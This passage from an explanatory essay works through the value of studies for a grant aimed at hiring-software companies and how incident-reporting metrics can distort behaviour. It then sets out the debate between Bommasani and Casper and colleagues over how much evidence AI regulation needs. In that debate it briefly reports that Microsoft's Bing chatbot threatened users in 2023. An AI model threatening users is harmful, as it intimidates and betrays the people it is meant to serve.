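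If a study could show beforehand whether the campaign would work, the funder would pay for the campaign only if it would. The funder would have a 50% chance of gaining $0.5 million and would otherwise keep its money, for an average gain of $0.25 million. Refusing outright gains nothing, so the study is worth up to $0.25 million.

A real study is worth less because it can be wrong. The trial with two hundred companies is relevant, but the largest company may not behave like the others. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the campaign works. After a favourable result, the grant has an expected net gain of 0.8 × $1.5 million − $1 million, or $0.2 million. The result will be favourable half the time, so the study is worth $0.1 million. If the study is right only two-thirds of the time, it is worth nothing to this funder, because the grant would break even after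 a favourable result.

A study can also be worth more than these figures suggest if several funders use it. A perfect study that settled the same question for five grants like this one would be worth up to $1.25 million, more than any one of the grants. No single funder would want to pay that much, so the funders would have to share the cost.

All these sums are right only if the company would never adopt the template without the grant. But it might adopt the template a year later anyway, when the law takes effect. If the $10 million is $1 million a year for ten years, the grant buys a 15% chance of one extra year. That chance is worth $150,000, so the grant loses $850,000. To break even, the extra year would have to be worth about $6.7 million. It could be worth that much if the company were about to sell a faulty tool to hundreds of new employers, but the funder would need a specific reason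 to believe this was the case.

Waiting for a study can be expensive for the same reason. In the earlier case, where the company might never adopt the template without the grant, suppose the study takes a year and applicants lose the first of ten years of benefit. A perfect study would then be worth $175,000 instead of $250,000.

### When measurement costs too much or does harm

A study is worth nothing if the funder would make the same decision whatever the result, and little if the funder is already fairly sure of the answer. If the funder in the example were 90% confident that the campaign worked, a perfect study would save it $1 million one time in ten, so it should pay at most $100,000 for the study. A controlled trial of a $20,000 workshop would probably cost more than the workshop, so the organisers would do better to keep a short record of who came and what they did afterwards.

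Measurement can also change the behaviour it is supposed to record. *Can Survey Measures Predict Key Performance Indicators of Safety?*, a study of the shipping industry, warns that when organisations set targets for the number of incident reports, staff may focus on the target and end up "reporting for the sake of reporting". A funder who paid the non-profit for every report filed would have the same problem, because the easiest way to get more reports is to encourage trivial ones.

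Punishing companies or staff for their reports discourages reporting. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that a culture of penalising staff who reported incidents was a major deterrent. A public ranking of hiring-software companies by number of reported incidents would therefore be a bad idea, since the most honest companies might come last. Anonymity could protect individual engineers, but only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow it.

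Reporting also takes time from other work. Managers and coordinators interviewed for *Experiences from ten years of incident reporting in health care* wanted to spend less time reporting incidents and more time preventing them. The managers saw few results, and one said staff would stop reporting if nothing improved. At a small software company, the engineer who answers the evaluator's questions may be the one who would otherwise repair the tool. The non-profit could reduce this burden by interviewing a random sample of 20 companies from each wave and using existing records for the rest.

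Evaluation can disrupt private persuasion especially easily. An executive who speaks frankly with a campaigner may stop doing so if an evaluator asks for notes of every meeting. The evaluator would learn more by agreeing to interview the executive a year later, even though her memory will be less reliable than notes.

### How much evidence should governments demand before they act?

A bad grant wastes a funder's money, but a government's mistake can affect a whole industry or the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Rules based on weak evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

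Some researchers want strong evidence before governments adopt strong rules. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to evidence and science that year when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Bommasani adds that policymakers also need agreement among scientists. He wants NeurIPS, a major AI conference, to organise this, with the UN's climate panel as a model. When the panel's authors can't agree, they describe the disagreement rather than vote, and they use standard terms for how likely each conclusion is.

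In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond to the 2024 article and argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also know less about harms that are hard to measure, and they have no records of disasters that have never happened. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited such gaps for years by insisting that governments needed more proof. Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Those ties justify reading the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

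In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they work. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because duties such as registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals of this kind.

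The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since called on governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms and protect outside researchers. Most of these proposals are also process rules. The main remaining disagreements are over how much evidence stronger rules require, and whether process rules are informative enough and impose a small enough burden to adopt without much evidence of their own.

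A cheap rule may achieve very little, so its cost should be compared with the harm it would prevent. Casper and colleagues instead compare the risk of extra paperwork from some of these rules with the risks of AI, and call it "practically negligible." Suppose a ban costs $60 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if a suspected risk is real. The ban is worthwhile if there is at least a 60% chance that the risk is real. A reporting duty that costs $2 million and would prevent $10 million of the same harm needs a 20% chance. If it would prevent only $1 million, it isn't worth its cost even when the risk is certain, unless the evidence it produces improves later decisions. New York's hiring law was a process rule, yet null compliance left researchers with little evidence of its effects.

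Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that policymakers cannot meaningfully estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends asking instead whether the same action would be justified under each credible possibility. It also advises assessors to consider how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and what the alternatives are. A duty to report incidents would be easier to justify this way than a ban, since it could be useful whether AI's worst harms turn out to be discrimination or something much more dangerous.

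*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that public institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they don't know, monitor the results and revise their rules. This works only if the institutions actually revise them. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, suggested that people who want evidence-based regulation should name in advance what evidence would justify action and what the action should be. This would make it harder for opponents of a rule to keep asking for more proof. Supporters should likewise name in advance the results that would lead them to repeal it.

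Regulators can also produce better evidence without exempting anyone from the law. New York City's enforcement department has agreed to interview employers about their hiring tools but can't visit them all at once. If it chose the order by lottery, researchers could compare employers visited in the first year with those still waiting, to learn whether visits change anything besides how many documents are posted online.
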